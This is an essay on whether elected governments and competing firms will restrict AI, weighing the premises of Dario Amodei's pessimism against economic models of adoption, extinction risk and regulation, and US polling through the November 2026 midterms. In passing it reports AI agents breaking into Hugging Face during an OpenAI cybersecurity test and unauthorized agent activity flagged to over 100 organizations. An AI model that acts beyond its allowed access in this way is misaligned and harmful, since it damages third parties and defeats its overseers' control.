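# Can democracies and markets govern AI when voters and firms resist limits?

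## The argument and its premises

One pessimistic view of artificial intelligence (AI) holds that elected governments and competing firms will not impose the limits that such a powerful technology needs, because voters do not press for limits and a firm that accepts them loses money and position to rivals that do not. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, calls AI "such a glittering prize" that humanity will struggle to place even modest limits on it. Amodei is himself a competitor, since he runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models).

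The sentence ends a complaint about American policy. Anthropic had argued for export controls on advanced chips and for what Amodei calls judicious regulation. US policymakers had largely rejected both, and he blamed the money at stake, which he put at trillions of dollars a year. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* singled out the sentence as his bleakest passage. The rest of the essay is less bleak and ends by saying that humanity can pass the test. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, observed that the text also serves as marketing for a company that presents itself as the careful one, though he did not accuse Amodei of insincerity. Rules would bind Anthropic, but they might also suit a firm that already spends heavily on safety. The claim therefore needs evidence beyond Amodei's word.

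By December 2026 the leading models could solve complicated, multistep problems without help and were writing code for their own development, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Some had also caused trouble outside the laboratory. In July, AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), reported that OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Few companies build such models. The heads of five American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic,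 xAI, Google and Meta) signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump in September, alongside the chipmaker Nvidia. Four of the five developers released 12 models in the six weeks to 18 November, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026).

### Five premises

Amodei's remark is a conclusion with most of the steps left out. With the steps put back, the argument goes:

1. Some restrictions are necessary before the harm occurs.
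2. Voters do not demand them strongly enough to decide elections.
3. Competing firms will not restrain themselves.
4. The organized interests with most at stake can block rules or weaken them.
5. Elected governments enact only what voters or organized interests press for.

Therefore necessary restrictions come too late, too weak or not at all.

A restriction is a binding rule that forbids, delays or sets conditions on developing or using a technology. It is necessary if, on the evidence available at the time, it can be expected to do more good than harm across everyone affected. Many proposed rules fail that test. Someone who thinks the current proposed AI rules would do more harm than good can reject the argument's first premise without taking a view on voters or lobbyists. Amodei partly shares this concern. He writes that regulation often backfires, especially where technology changes quickly,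 and he asks for limited rules until it is clearer whether the evidence supports stronger ones.

The rest of the argument is that neither governments nor firms would adopt a necessary rule. If governments act only under pressure, and voters push too weakly for the rule while the best-organized parties push against it, it will not become law. Firms could still restrain themselves voluntarily, so the argument also needs its premise about firms. Amodei's version is that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast". He adds that authoritarian states would continue even if every democracy stopped.

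He departs from the list on voters. He thinks the public is very concerned about AI, but that some of the concern is directed at the wrong targets, such as the water that data centers use, and that public concern had not changed policy as of January. This problem calls for a different remedy than apathy would.

The argument has two logical weak points. First, organized interests that can block rules may not want to. Anthropic asked for some rules, and AP reports that an advocacy group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign in December for a halt to all frontier AI development. Second, the conclusion follows only if the interests opposed to restriction outweigh those in favor, and that balance can shift from one year to the next.

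The premise about governments is also a stronger claim than it looks. Officials sometimes act from conviction or fear of being blamed for a disaster, and courts and agencies can act without anyone campaigning. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's "SI Force" has set 31 December as the date by which frontier developers should hire outside safety auditors. It is hard to say whether this counts against the premise, because the public was already alarmed and the September accord, which also calls for outside auditors, is not binding.

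If a reader gives each of the argument's five premises an 80% chance of being true and treats them as independent, the chance that all five are true is about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This calculation somewhat understates the argument's strength, because the premises describe tendencies and the conclusion could be true even if one of them is false. For example, voters who cared a great deal could still lose to a determined lobby.

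### Four terms

Most of the reasoning behind the premises rests on four ideas from economics and political science.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who choose it. A household that burns damp wood saves on heating, while its neighbors breathe the smoke. Hugging Face bore a cost of this kind when another company's test affected its systems. Even a prudent firm may take too much risk because it counts its own potential losses but leaves out many of those that would fall on others. Firms can also leave out benefits to others. Patients gain more from a new drug than its maker earns, so a rule that stops the drug can cost society far more than it costs the firm.

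A *collective action problem* arises when all would gain if all acted, but each gains by leaving the effort to others. For example, flatmates may all want a clean kitchen but each prefer that someone else do the washing-up. Frontier AI developers may face this problem in slowing development. On 12 September, Amodei urged AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. In November, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, found that Anthropic was improving its own models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

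That finding is only suggestive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times and warned that an index built from easily checked tasks may exaggerate the gain. Outsiders cannot verify much of the finding because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR also compared October 2026 with a period that ended a year before, and its review closed on 29 October, less than seven weeks after Amodei's appeal, so the speed-up is little evidence of whether Anthropic acted on the appeal. It is consistent with a market in which no developer can safely slow down. Late in the year a new Claude model replaced one of Google's at the top of an independent index, and PYMNTS's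 *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* wrote that the frontier had changed hands "again".

*Salience* is how much weight a voter gives an issue when choosing a candidate, as distinct from which side the voter takes. Someone may favor longer library hours but never choose a councillor for that reason. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, which shows which side people take but almost nothing about how many votes depend on the issue. Exit polls come closer to measuring salience, and any defense of the premise about voters has to account for one from November 2026. In that poll, cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice.

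Interests are *concentrated* when a few parties each have a large stake, and *diffuse* when many people each have a small one. Suppose a city plans to replace the parking outside a furniture shop with a bus lane. The shopkeeper may lose a third of his trade, so he comes to every meeting. None of the ten thousand bus passengers comes, because each would save only two minutes. In AI policy, the party with the concentrated interest is often a very large company. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Any risk to national security was spread thinly across the public. This sequence does not prove that the lobbying caused the decision, and none of the chips approved for Chinese buyers had shipped by May.

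Organized interests also lose. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws out of a budget bill. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, had written to ask him for a veto. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) counts both as defeats for the industry. The premise about organized interests can therefore be only that they win often enough, or on the rules that matter most, not that they always win.

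### Slow, captured or mistaken

People who say that democracies cannot govern AI may mean that democracies are slow, that industry has captured them, or that their voters want the wrong thing. Someone can believe any one of these and deny the other two.

Slowness is the easiest problem to see. Three bills under discussion in Congress in December 2026 would let the federal government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, to be the strongest, but they call time its biggest problem because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If a developer is improving its models at twice the earlier pace, it would make what used to be three years of progress in that time. The remedy is for lawmakers to delegate authority in advance. The same draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a model almost at once.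 The Secretary could use this power without changing voters' minds or defeating a lobby, but its supporters would have to do both to get it enacted.

Slowness matters to the argument because of the words "before the harm occurs", although it is not one of the five premises. A slow legislature can govern a slow technology well enough, and it can also govern a fast one if the early harms are small and instructive.

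Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is steered toward the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. A captured government may act very quickly when the industry wants something. The usual remedies are disclosure of lobbying, limits on political money, and expert staff who do not depend on the industry for information or future jobs. Amodei describes a form of capture that these remedies would do little to prevent. Data centers, he writes, account for a substantial fraction of US economic growth, which ties the government's political interests to the companies' financial ones whether or not anyone lobbies.

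People on either side of the debate over AI limits can argue that voters want the wrong thing. Amodei thinks that bans on data centers would not address the real dangers. CCIA's chief economist, using the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, estimated that overriding state AI laws with federal law would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Anyone who accepts that estimate will think that voters who back state laws are making an expensive mistake. Remedies range from better information and public deliberation to taking some decisions away from voters. Doubts about electorates expressed by the philosophers Hans Jonas and, later, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu raise that last possibility.

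Each of these remedies addresses one failure but can worsen another, so anyone proposing a reform needs to know which failure is the main one. Faster lawmaking helps if democracy is too slow, but if industry has captured the legislature, it lets companies get the rules they want sooner. Referendums bypass lobbyists but give mistaken voters more influence. An agency insulated from elections is protected from a misguided public, but companies may find it easier to win over because few other people are watching.

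### What "adequately" means

Whether democracies and markets govern AI adequately depends on the standard, and at least three are in use.

The absence of catastrophe is the simplest measure of governance, but a poor one. It depends on luck as well as on how careful a society is, and a government could achieve it by forbidding almost everything, including cures.

A different standard is whether benefit and risk were well balanced, given what people could have known at the time. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion and cuts the chance of a $2 trillion loss from 3% to 2%. The expected saving is $20 billion, so the rule is worth having, even though the loss was unlikely either way and voters may remember only what the rule cost.

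"Adequately" may instead describe the procedure. On this reading, if citizens had a fair say and honest information and chose to run the risk, they governed themselves adequately whatever the outcome.

The argument needs the standard of balance because its first premise defines a necessary restriction by its benefits and drawbacks. Under a purely procedural standard, there would be little to object to if voters heard the evidence and decided that they cared more about rents, since the procedure would have worked. The standard of balance gives a different answer because it counts everyone affected, including foreigners and people not yet born, who have no vote. Fair procedure still matters to the choice of remedy, since a government could get the balance right and still treat its citizens unfairly by ignoring them.

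If catastrophe is at all likely, the standard of balance is in practice close to the standard of no catastrophe. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, Hindustan Times reports. At odds near these, avoiding disaster outweighs almost every other consideration. But these estimates are personal judgments, and no one has a way to measure the true odds. If the true odds are a thousand times lower, ordinary harms such as delayed medicines and lost income matter much more.

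Judging governance by its balance of benefits and harms also means that passing a harmful restriction is a failure, just as failing to pass a needed one is. So a vote by a legislature or a town to limit AI refutes the argument only if the limit does more good than harm.

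## When a restriction is necessary

The argument's first premise is that waiting for harm before making a rule is sometimes a mistake, though it is often sensible. If a new kind of heater burns people, its maker can recall it and compensate the victims, and lawmakers can write a better rule because they know what went wrong. Two economic models help show when waiting is a mistake, and why people who understand the risks can still disagree about it.

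### A technology with unknown dangers

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. At the start, nobody knows whether the new technology will turn out to have very harmful uses, an outcome called a disaster. If a disaster occurs, each sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. For example, schools might discover that language models harm learning only after it has become impossible to remove them.

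Society learns by waiting, since every year without a disaster is some evidence that none is coming. In a numerical example from Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper, people initially see a 20% chance of a disaster, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. Two years without a disaster lower their estimate only to 18%, while 20 years lower it to about 8% and 40 years to about 3%.

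A planner who counted everyone's gains and losses would let a sector switch when the extra output from switching now exceeded the expected loss, which is:

(chance of a disaster this year) × (chance that the sector cannot switch back) × (value of what it would then lose)

As years pass without a disaster, the chance of one falls and the new technology's lead grows. The planner therefore lets sectors switch one after another, beginning with those where a disaster would do the least damage. In this model, delay is justified only because damage can be irreversible. If every sector could always switch back, the expected loss would be zero and each sector should switch as soon as the new technology produced more.

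In the working paper's example, half the sectors using the new technology when disaster strikes cannot stop using it, and the yearly damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. Full adoption then takes about 40 years. Putting the same numbers into the model's formula shows that no sector switches for about 18 years, and that 3% have switched after 20 years and 29% after 30. The example may understate the benefits lost by waiting, because the two technologies begin equally good and early adopters would gain almost nothing. If the new technology were already much better than the old one, a shorter wait would be justified.

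Faster improvement can call for slower adoption. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years, although the first sectors switch earlier. Adoption slows because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and because a permanent loss matters more when it grows quickly. At the example's discount rate of 4%, a loss that starts at $1 a year and grows with the technology is worth about $71 today if growth is 2.6%, and $500 if growth is 3.8%. Postponing adoption by a year still gives up only one year's gain. The case for slower adoption holds when a disaster would be bad enough that society would want to abandon the technology. If the benefits would still outweigh the damage, faster growth can be a reason to adopt sooner.

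Firms leave externalities out of this calculation, so they switch too early. A social media company, for example, might profit from disinformation that damages democracy. A tax equal to the expected damage each firm ignores would correct this, if the government could set it sector by sector. The tax could be high enough to amount to a ban. At the example's starting values, a sector in which the ignored damage was four times its output would owe about 1.4 times its output every year.

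A single tax for all sectors would work less well because it delays every firm without changing the order in which they switch. Suppose a disaster in social media would cost the public five times the sector's output but cost the platforms only an amount equal to their output, while a disaster in drug manufacturing would cost the public and the drug makers each twice that sector's output. The drug makers should switch first, but under any uniform tax the platforms do, because they have less to lose. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a rule that bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leaves the others free. They prove that if firms in every sector ignore part of the damage, some version of this rule does better than leaving firms alone. Adding a uniform tax generally does better still.

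The model supports the premise whenever damage is partly irreversible and firms ignore some of that damage. It does not show how dangerous AI is. Acemoglu and Lensman call their work a first attempt and say there is huge uncertainty about what numbers the model should use.

### How much risk is worth taking

Even people who agreed on the numbers could disagree about the right policy. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asked how long a society should run a hypothetical AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

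His answer depends on how much a year of life is worth. Estimates for the United States put it at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. At that value, the 1% risk of death from running the AI for another year is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so society should continue. As people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain. In general, it should stop when the ratio of the value of a year of life to yearly consumption equals the growth rate divided by the risk.

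How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. On that assumption, the value of a year of life rises slowly, reaching 10 only when consumption has grown about 55-fold. At 10% annual growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is about one in three (1 − e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.33).

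If each doubling of consumption adds only half as much well-being as the one before, the coefficient in Jones's formula is 2 and the relative value of a year of life is 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. This value is 6 today and reaches 10 when c is about 1.57. In this case, society should stop after about 4.5 years, having run a 4% risk of extinction.

The risk estimate matters just as much. At a risk of 2% a year, the first year would bring the equivalent of losing 12% of a year's consumption to gain 10%, so society should not run the AI at all under either assumption. Running it stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 1.7% a year. Jones says he made up both the 1% and the 2%, and that the range of uncertainty surely includes both.

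In a second version of the model, society faces a single gamble. If the AI does not kill everyone at once, it makes consumption grow by 10% a year instead of 2%, and it may also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| How quickly extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and half as many deaths | Infinite consumption at once |
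|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Coefficient of 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| Coefficient of 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With a coefficient of 2 or 3, well-being has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth justifies little risk. Longer lives justify much more, because a lower death rate offsets the risk of dying from AI. Suppose Amodei's one-in-four chance of things going very badly meant extinction, which is more than he said. Someone with a coefficient of 2 who expected AI to halve the death rate would accept the gamble, and someone else with the same coefficient who expected only growth would refuse it. Neither has to be short-sighted or paid by the industry. Jones also notes that poor people gain more from growth and so have reason to accept more risk than rich people do.

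Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on how AI affects death rates. With a coefficient of 2 and infinite consumption on offer, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves death rates unchanged. If AI halves them, the acceptable risk rises from about 30% to 91%, because so many future people would live longer.

A government that refuses to restrict AI may therefore be acting on a defensible view of the stakes, so its refusal alone is not evidence that democracy has failed. But the model leaves out the option of making AI safer before running it. It also counts a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and people who think extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table allows.

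In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values avoiding a 1% risk of death at about $100,000 for the average American, more than a year's output per person. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even without counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more spending against catastrophes. So even people who would accept AI's risks should usually pay to reduce them. But public spending is not a restriction, and support for it does not show that anyone should have to slow down.

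### The Collingridge dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner avoids the dilemma because the danger becomes known over time, however few sectors use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, objects that regulators may learn about harms only from real use. In that case, they learn nothing by delaying, and faster adoption brings both the benefits and the warnings sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption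 to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without putting AI on the market.

Gans's objection is strong for harms like these, which build up gradually and which governments can partly repair, but weak where a single use could cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. Some dangers also become apparent before release, as in the Hugging Face break-in, although in that case the test itself caused the harm.

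In practice people learn both by using a technology and by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both. In the model, a firm decides how fast to scale up a technology and cannot reverse what it has done. The firm cares too little about harm to others or gains too much from success, and the regulator does not know what the firm knows or exactly what it wants. The regulator's best policy is to cap how far the technology may grow in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. A firm that goes slower than the cap probably has private reasons for caution, and the public benefits from them.

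Among policies with the same worst-case guarantee, this speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. But the proof assumes the regulator wants what the public wants. According to the pessimistic argument, governments may not behave that way, so a speed limit might never become law even if it is the right policy.

Some politicians would resolve the dilemma by waiting for proof. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes how California members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, and Governor Gavin Newsom opposed a state AI safety bill, SB 1047, partly because nobody had observed the disasters it was meant to prevent. A short period without disasters is only weak evidence of safety, as the fall from 20% to 18% in two years shows. A government that always waits for observed harm will avoid many foolish rules, but it will act too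 late on any harm that it cannot undo.

*Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance (Winter and Bullock, 2026), points out that governments find it difficult and costly to change how they regulate once they have chosen an approach. It also notes that rules can go out of date quickly. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If SB 1047 had become law, California would have needed another law to fix the definition of a covered model.

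### Restrictions that cost more than they save

*Dark Speculation* (2025) discusses what happens if a regulator greatly overestimates the probability or severity of a catastrophe. In the earlier example, a rule cost $10 billion and had an expected saving of $20 billion. If the regulator had overestimated the risk tenfold, the expected saving would be only $2 billion, and the rule would leave society $8 billion worse off. Regulators may have restricted nuclear power and genetically modified crops too much.

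Restricting AI too much may have as many victims as an accident, though they are harder to identify. If AI halved a death rate of 1%, it would save about 40 million lives a year in a world of 8 billion people, and a rule that delayed it by a year would result in that many more deaths. Jones uses the halving as an illustration, not a forecast, but anyone who counts speculative deaths from AI should also count speculative deaths from going without it.

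The precautionary principle gives little help in choosing between these errors. Its strictest form forbids any activity that might endanger the public until someone proves it safe. Winter and Bullock reject that version because it ignores the harm a prohibition may do. Milder versions weigh that harm against the danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) relies on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which allows governments to act against a possible catastrophe without conclusive evidence. Sunstein would have them choose the cheapest methods that work.

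Winter and Bullock accept the theory but doubt that it shows what to do about AI. Restrictions in democracies might only leave the research to authoritarian states. AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. These are reasons to compare particular policies, but they do not show that every restriction would backfire. For example, requiring a developer to secure its models against theft would be unlikely to drive its research abroad.

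### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think drastic restrictions on AI would be a mistake. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that AI may transform the economy, but they expect this to take decades and expect people to remain in control.

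A better model changes the economy only after companies build products with it and workers change how they do their jobs. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis-detection tool that had done well in its own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, yet it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Models have improved a great deal since then, but hospitals still have to reorganize to use them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, some of the gradual adoption that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend will happen without any new law.

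One of critics' three main objections to drastic measures is that nobody can calculate the risk. Insurers can price car accidents because there have been millions of them, but there are no comparable past events for an AI catastrophe and no precise model of one. Experts' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. On this view, Jones's exercise relies on a 1% risk estimate that no one can calculate.

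Another objection concerns freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people on the strength of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, applies this principle to measures they call extraordinary. A measure is more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, if it responds to anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. They cite encryption as a warning. The US government feared that encryption would help criminals, so it restricted exports of the technology and wanted a way to read private messages. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

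Their last objection is practical. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands would require licenses and probably a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The techniques are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. Restricting AI this way would also leave more of society dependent on a few models, so one flaw could affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. For instance, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA or help hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their software. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

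Narayanan and Kapoor argue against some restrictions, but not against regulation in general. They support reporting requirements and whistleblower protections, and they want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than the two expect. A reviewer for Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, noted that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

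Slow adoption offers less protection against misuse and accidents than against sudden unemployment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for companies to reorganize. They were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who argues that AI is abnormal because even its developers do not know what a new model will be able to do. The break-in at Hugging Face two months later partly supports his argument. *AI as Normal Technology* locates the risks mainly in the deployment of AI, but the agents did their damage during a test. A single break-in does not make a catastrophe likely, but it does show that rules about deployment alone would miss some of the danger.

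### Irreversible harm and the case for preparing first

Resilience depends on being able to recover, so the case for it is weakest when harm is irreversible. A hospital can restore its files after a cyberattack, but no preparation would let humanity recover from extinction, and it might never recover from a dictatorship entrenched by AI. Irreversible harm is also the condition under which delay is justified in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The lack of reliable probabilities does not favor doing nothing, because a government that leaves AI alone is also guessing, either that the risk is small or that it will see the danger in time.

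Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to build the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. Governments could do this without first settling how large the risk is. Winter and Bullock see a real possibility that, within ten years, AI will bring changes as large as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do. Because the systems would have military uses, they argue, some government control is inevitable, and an unprepared government would exercise it badly. Preparation takes years, since governments must hire scarce experts and set up secure ways to test models. If they begin only when the danger is obvious, they will probably be too late.

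In practice, preparation means requiring developers to report on their most capable models and, later, to accept independent audits. It also means protecting employees who warn the government, paying for more safety tests, and writing rules that take effect only if a specified danger appears. The burden can be very light. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. Winter and Bullock would let governments spend almost without limit on preparation, because they argue that even a 5% chance of improving such a large transition would justify the cost.

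Under this plan, a well-informed government may still do nothing, for any of the reasons in the pessimistic argument, and if AI improves quickly, the danger may appear too late for a conditional rule to help. The plan also reduces accountability. Winter and Bullock want agencies to update definitions without a new law each time, and they concede that this gives unelected officials more power over an important technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit would avoid the delay because the cap is in place from the start, but a cap set too low would hold back useful technology until someone raised it.

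Reporting and auditing requirements are still restrictions, and the first premise is most secure when applied to them. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. An auditing rule that cost $100 million would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of catastrophe by one in 20,000, while a pause in development that cost $200 billion would have to cut it by one in ten. People whose estimates of the danger differ a hundredfold could agree on the audits and still disagree, in good faith, about the pause.

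## What voters want from AI policy

The argument's second premise is that voters do not demand necessary restrictions strongly enough to decide elections. In polls, most Americans say that AI is bad for society and that they want more regulation, which seems to contradict this premise. But opinion research can measure at least four things, and people often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

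A pollster can ask which side someone takes on an issue, such as whether the government should regulate AI more. She can also ask how much the issue matters to the person's vote and what the person would give up to get the rule, such as faster progress or cheaper electricity. The person's behavior as a consumer may not match any of these answers. Someone might, without contradicting herself, think that AI is developing too fast, vote on the price of gasoline, refuse to pay anything for slower progress and use a chatbot every day.

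### Which side people take

Most Americans want the federal government to do more to regulate AI. In a survey of 2,545 adults by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos between 9 and 13 October 2026, two-thirds said it was doing too little and only 22% said it was doing about the right amount, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Among Republicans, 54% said it was doing too little, although the Republican president had called warnings about AI a hoax.

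In the ABC poll, 57% of Americans said that AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. Two-thirds wanted more regulation, and the same share opposed building new data centers in the country. Some reports say that two-thirds of Americans expect AI to harm society, but in this poll that figure applies to the questions about regulation and data centers.

In the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast. About 81% thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while 45% said the same of competing with China, according to *ABD'de yaşayanların büyük bir kısmı yapay zekanın 'çok hızlı' geliştiğini düşünüyor* in Cumhuriyet. British opinion looks similar. In a survey of about 3,500 UK residents, published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable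 with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey.

Almost nobody opposes human control in principle, however, so a large majority for it is weak evidence of support for any particular bill. Someone who thought California was right to veto SB 1047 could still call human control extremely important. Voters also disagree about who should regulate AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The most popular choice was the least trustworthy regulator according to the pessimistic argument, though its lead was within the margin of error.

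Voters who want more regulation also have no obvious party to vote for. In the ABC poll, 49% trusted neither party on AI, 26% trusted the Democrats more and 19% the Republicans. The AP-NORC poll had a similar result, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and even among people who identify with a party, only about half thought their own side would handle AI better. This gives the premise some support, because a voter may care a great deal about AI and still be unable to express that in a choice between two candidates.

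### What people would give up

Eight in ten voters in the December Fox News poll also preferred a careful approach that managed AI's risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Taken literally, this means most voters would accept losing some ground to China in return for safety.

Other answers suggest that voters would not accept falling far behind. In September 2026 CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults, most of whom thought that the United States needed AI to be competitive and had to develop it faster than China. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether, and the most common preference was to slow it down, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The United States may not be able to slow down and stay ahead unless China slows down too. The Fox News question did not say how far the country would fall behind, so respondents could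 choose caution without deciding how far behind they would let it fall.

Support for a halt depends heavily on how a pollster describes it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe. That is compatible with the CBS result, since a conditional pause sounds milder than stopping. But if nobody can prove such a system safe, the two policies have the same effect. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, describes another survey in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Voters can easily oppose a product that does not exist yet, because they lose nothing they already have.

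Poll questions about electricity come closer to presenting voters with a real price. In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 people, many said they would support a new data center in their area even if it raised their power bills slightly, according to E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*. Many also said they knew little about the facilities, and opinions based on so little knowledge can change quickly. In January 2026, 37% of Politico's respondents supported a data center within three miles of home and 28% opposed it. By late summer, 24% supported it and 41% opposed it. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) attributes the national swing to worries about electricity rates, water use and jobs.

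A more useful poll question would include the cost of a rule. Spread over roughly 130 million American households, the hypothetical $100 million audit rule from the last section would cost each household less than a dollar, and the $200 billion pause would cost each about $1,500. People who want "more regulation" might all pay for the audits, while few would pay for the pause. Legislators can't tell from the polls described here which supporters would pay for the pause and which would pay only for the audits, though the difference would matter a great deal to them.

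### How much AI counted in November

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 provide better evidence of how much the issue matters to voters. In an NBC News exit poll reported by Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23% of voters called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Seventy-six percent said they would oppose a new one in their community.

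The figures come from interviews with about 80,000 voters across all 50 states, which the polling firm SSRS conducted for AP, NBC, CBS and four other news organizations (AP report carried by Boston 25 News, 2026). Similar numbers from different networks are therefore probably one finding reported several times. The margin of sampling error is only 0.6 percentage points, but it does not account for any bias introduced because SSRS did not select all of the respondents at random.

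News organizations also describe the question differently. Nazzaro and Frazin refer to "data centers", AP to "AI data centers" and The Free Press Journal to "AI and data centers". AP helped to commission the survey, so its version is probably closest to the questionnaire. If so, a voter could have called the subject crucial because of her electricity bill without having any opinion about AI models, so the 56% should not count as the share who voted on AI.

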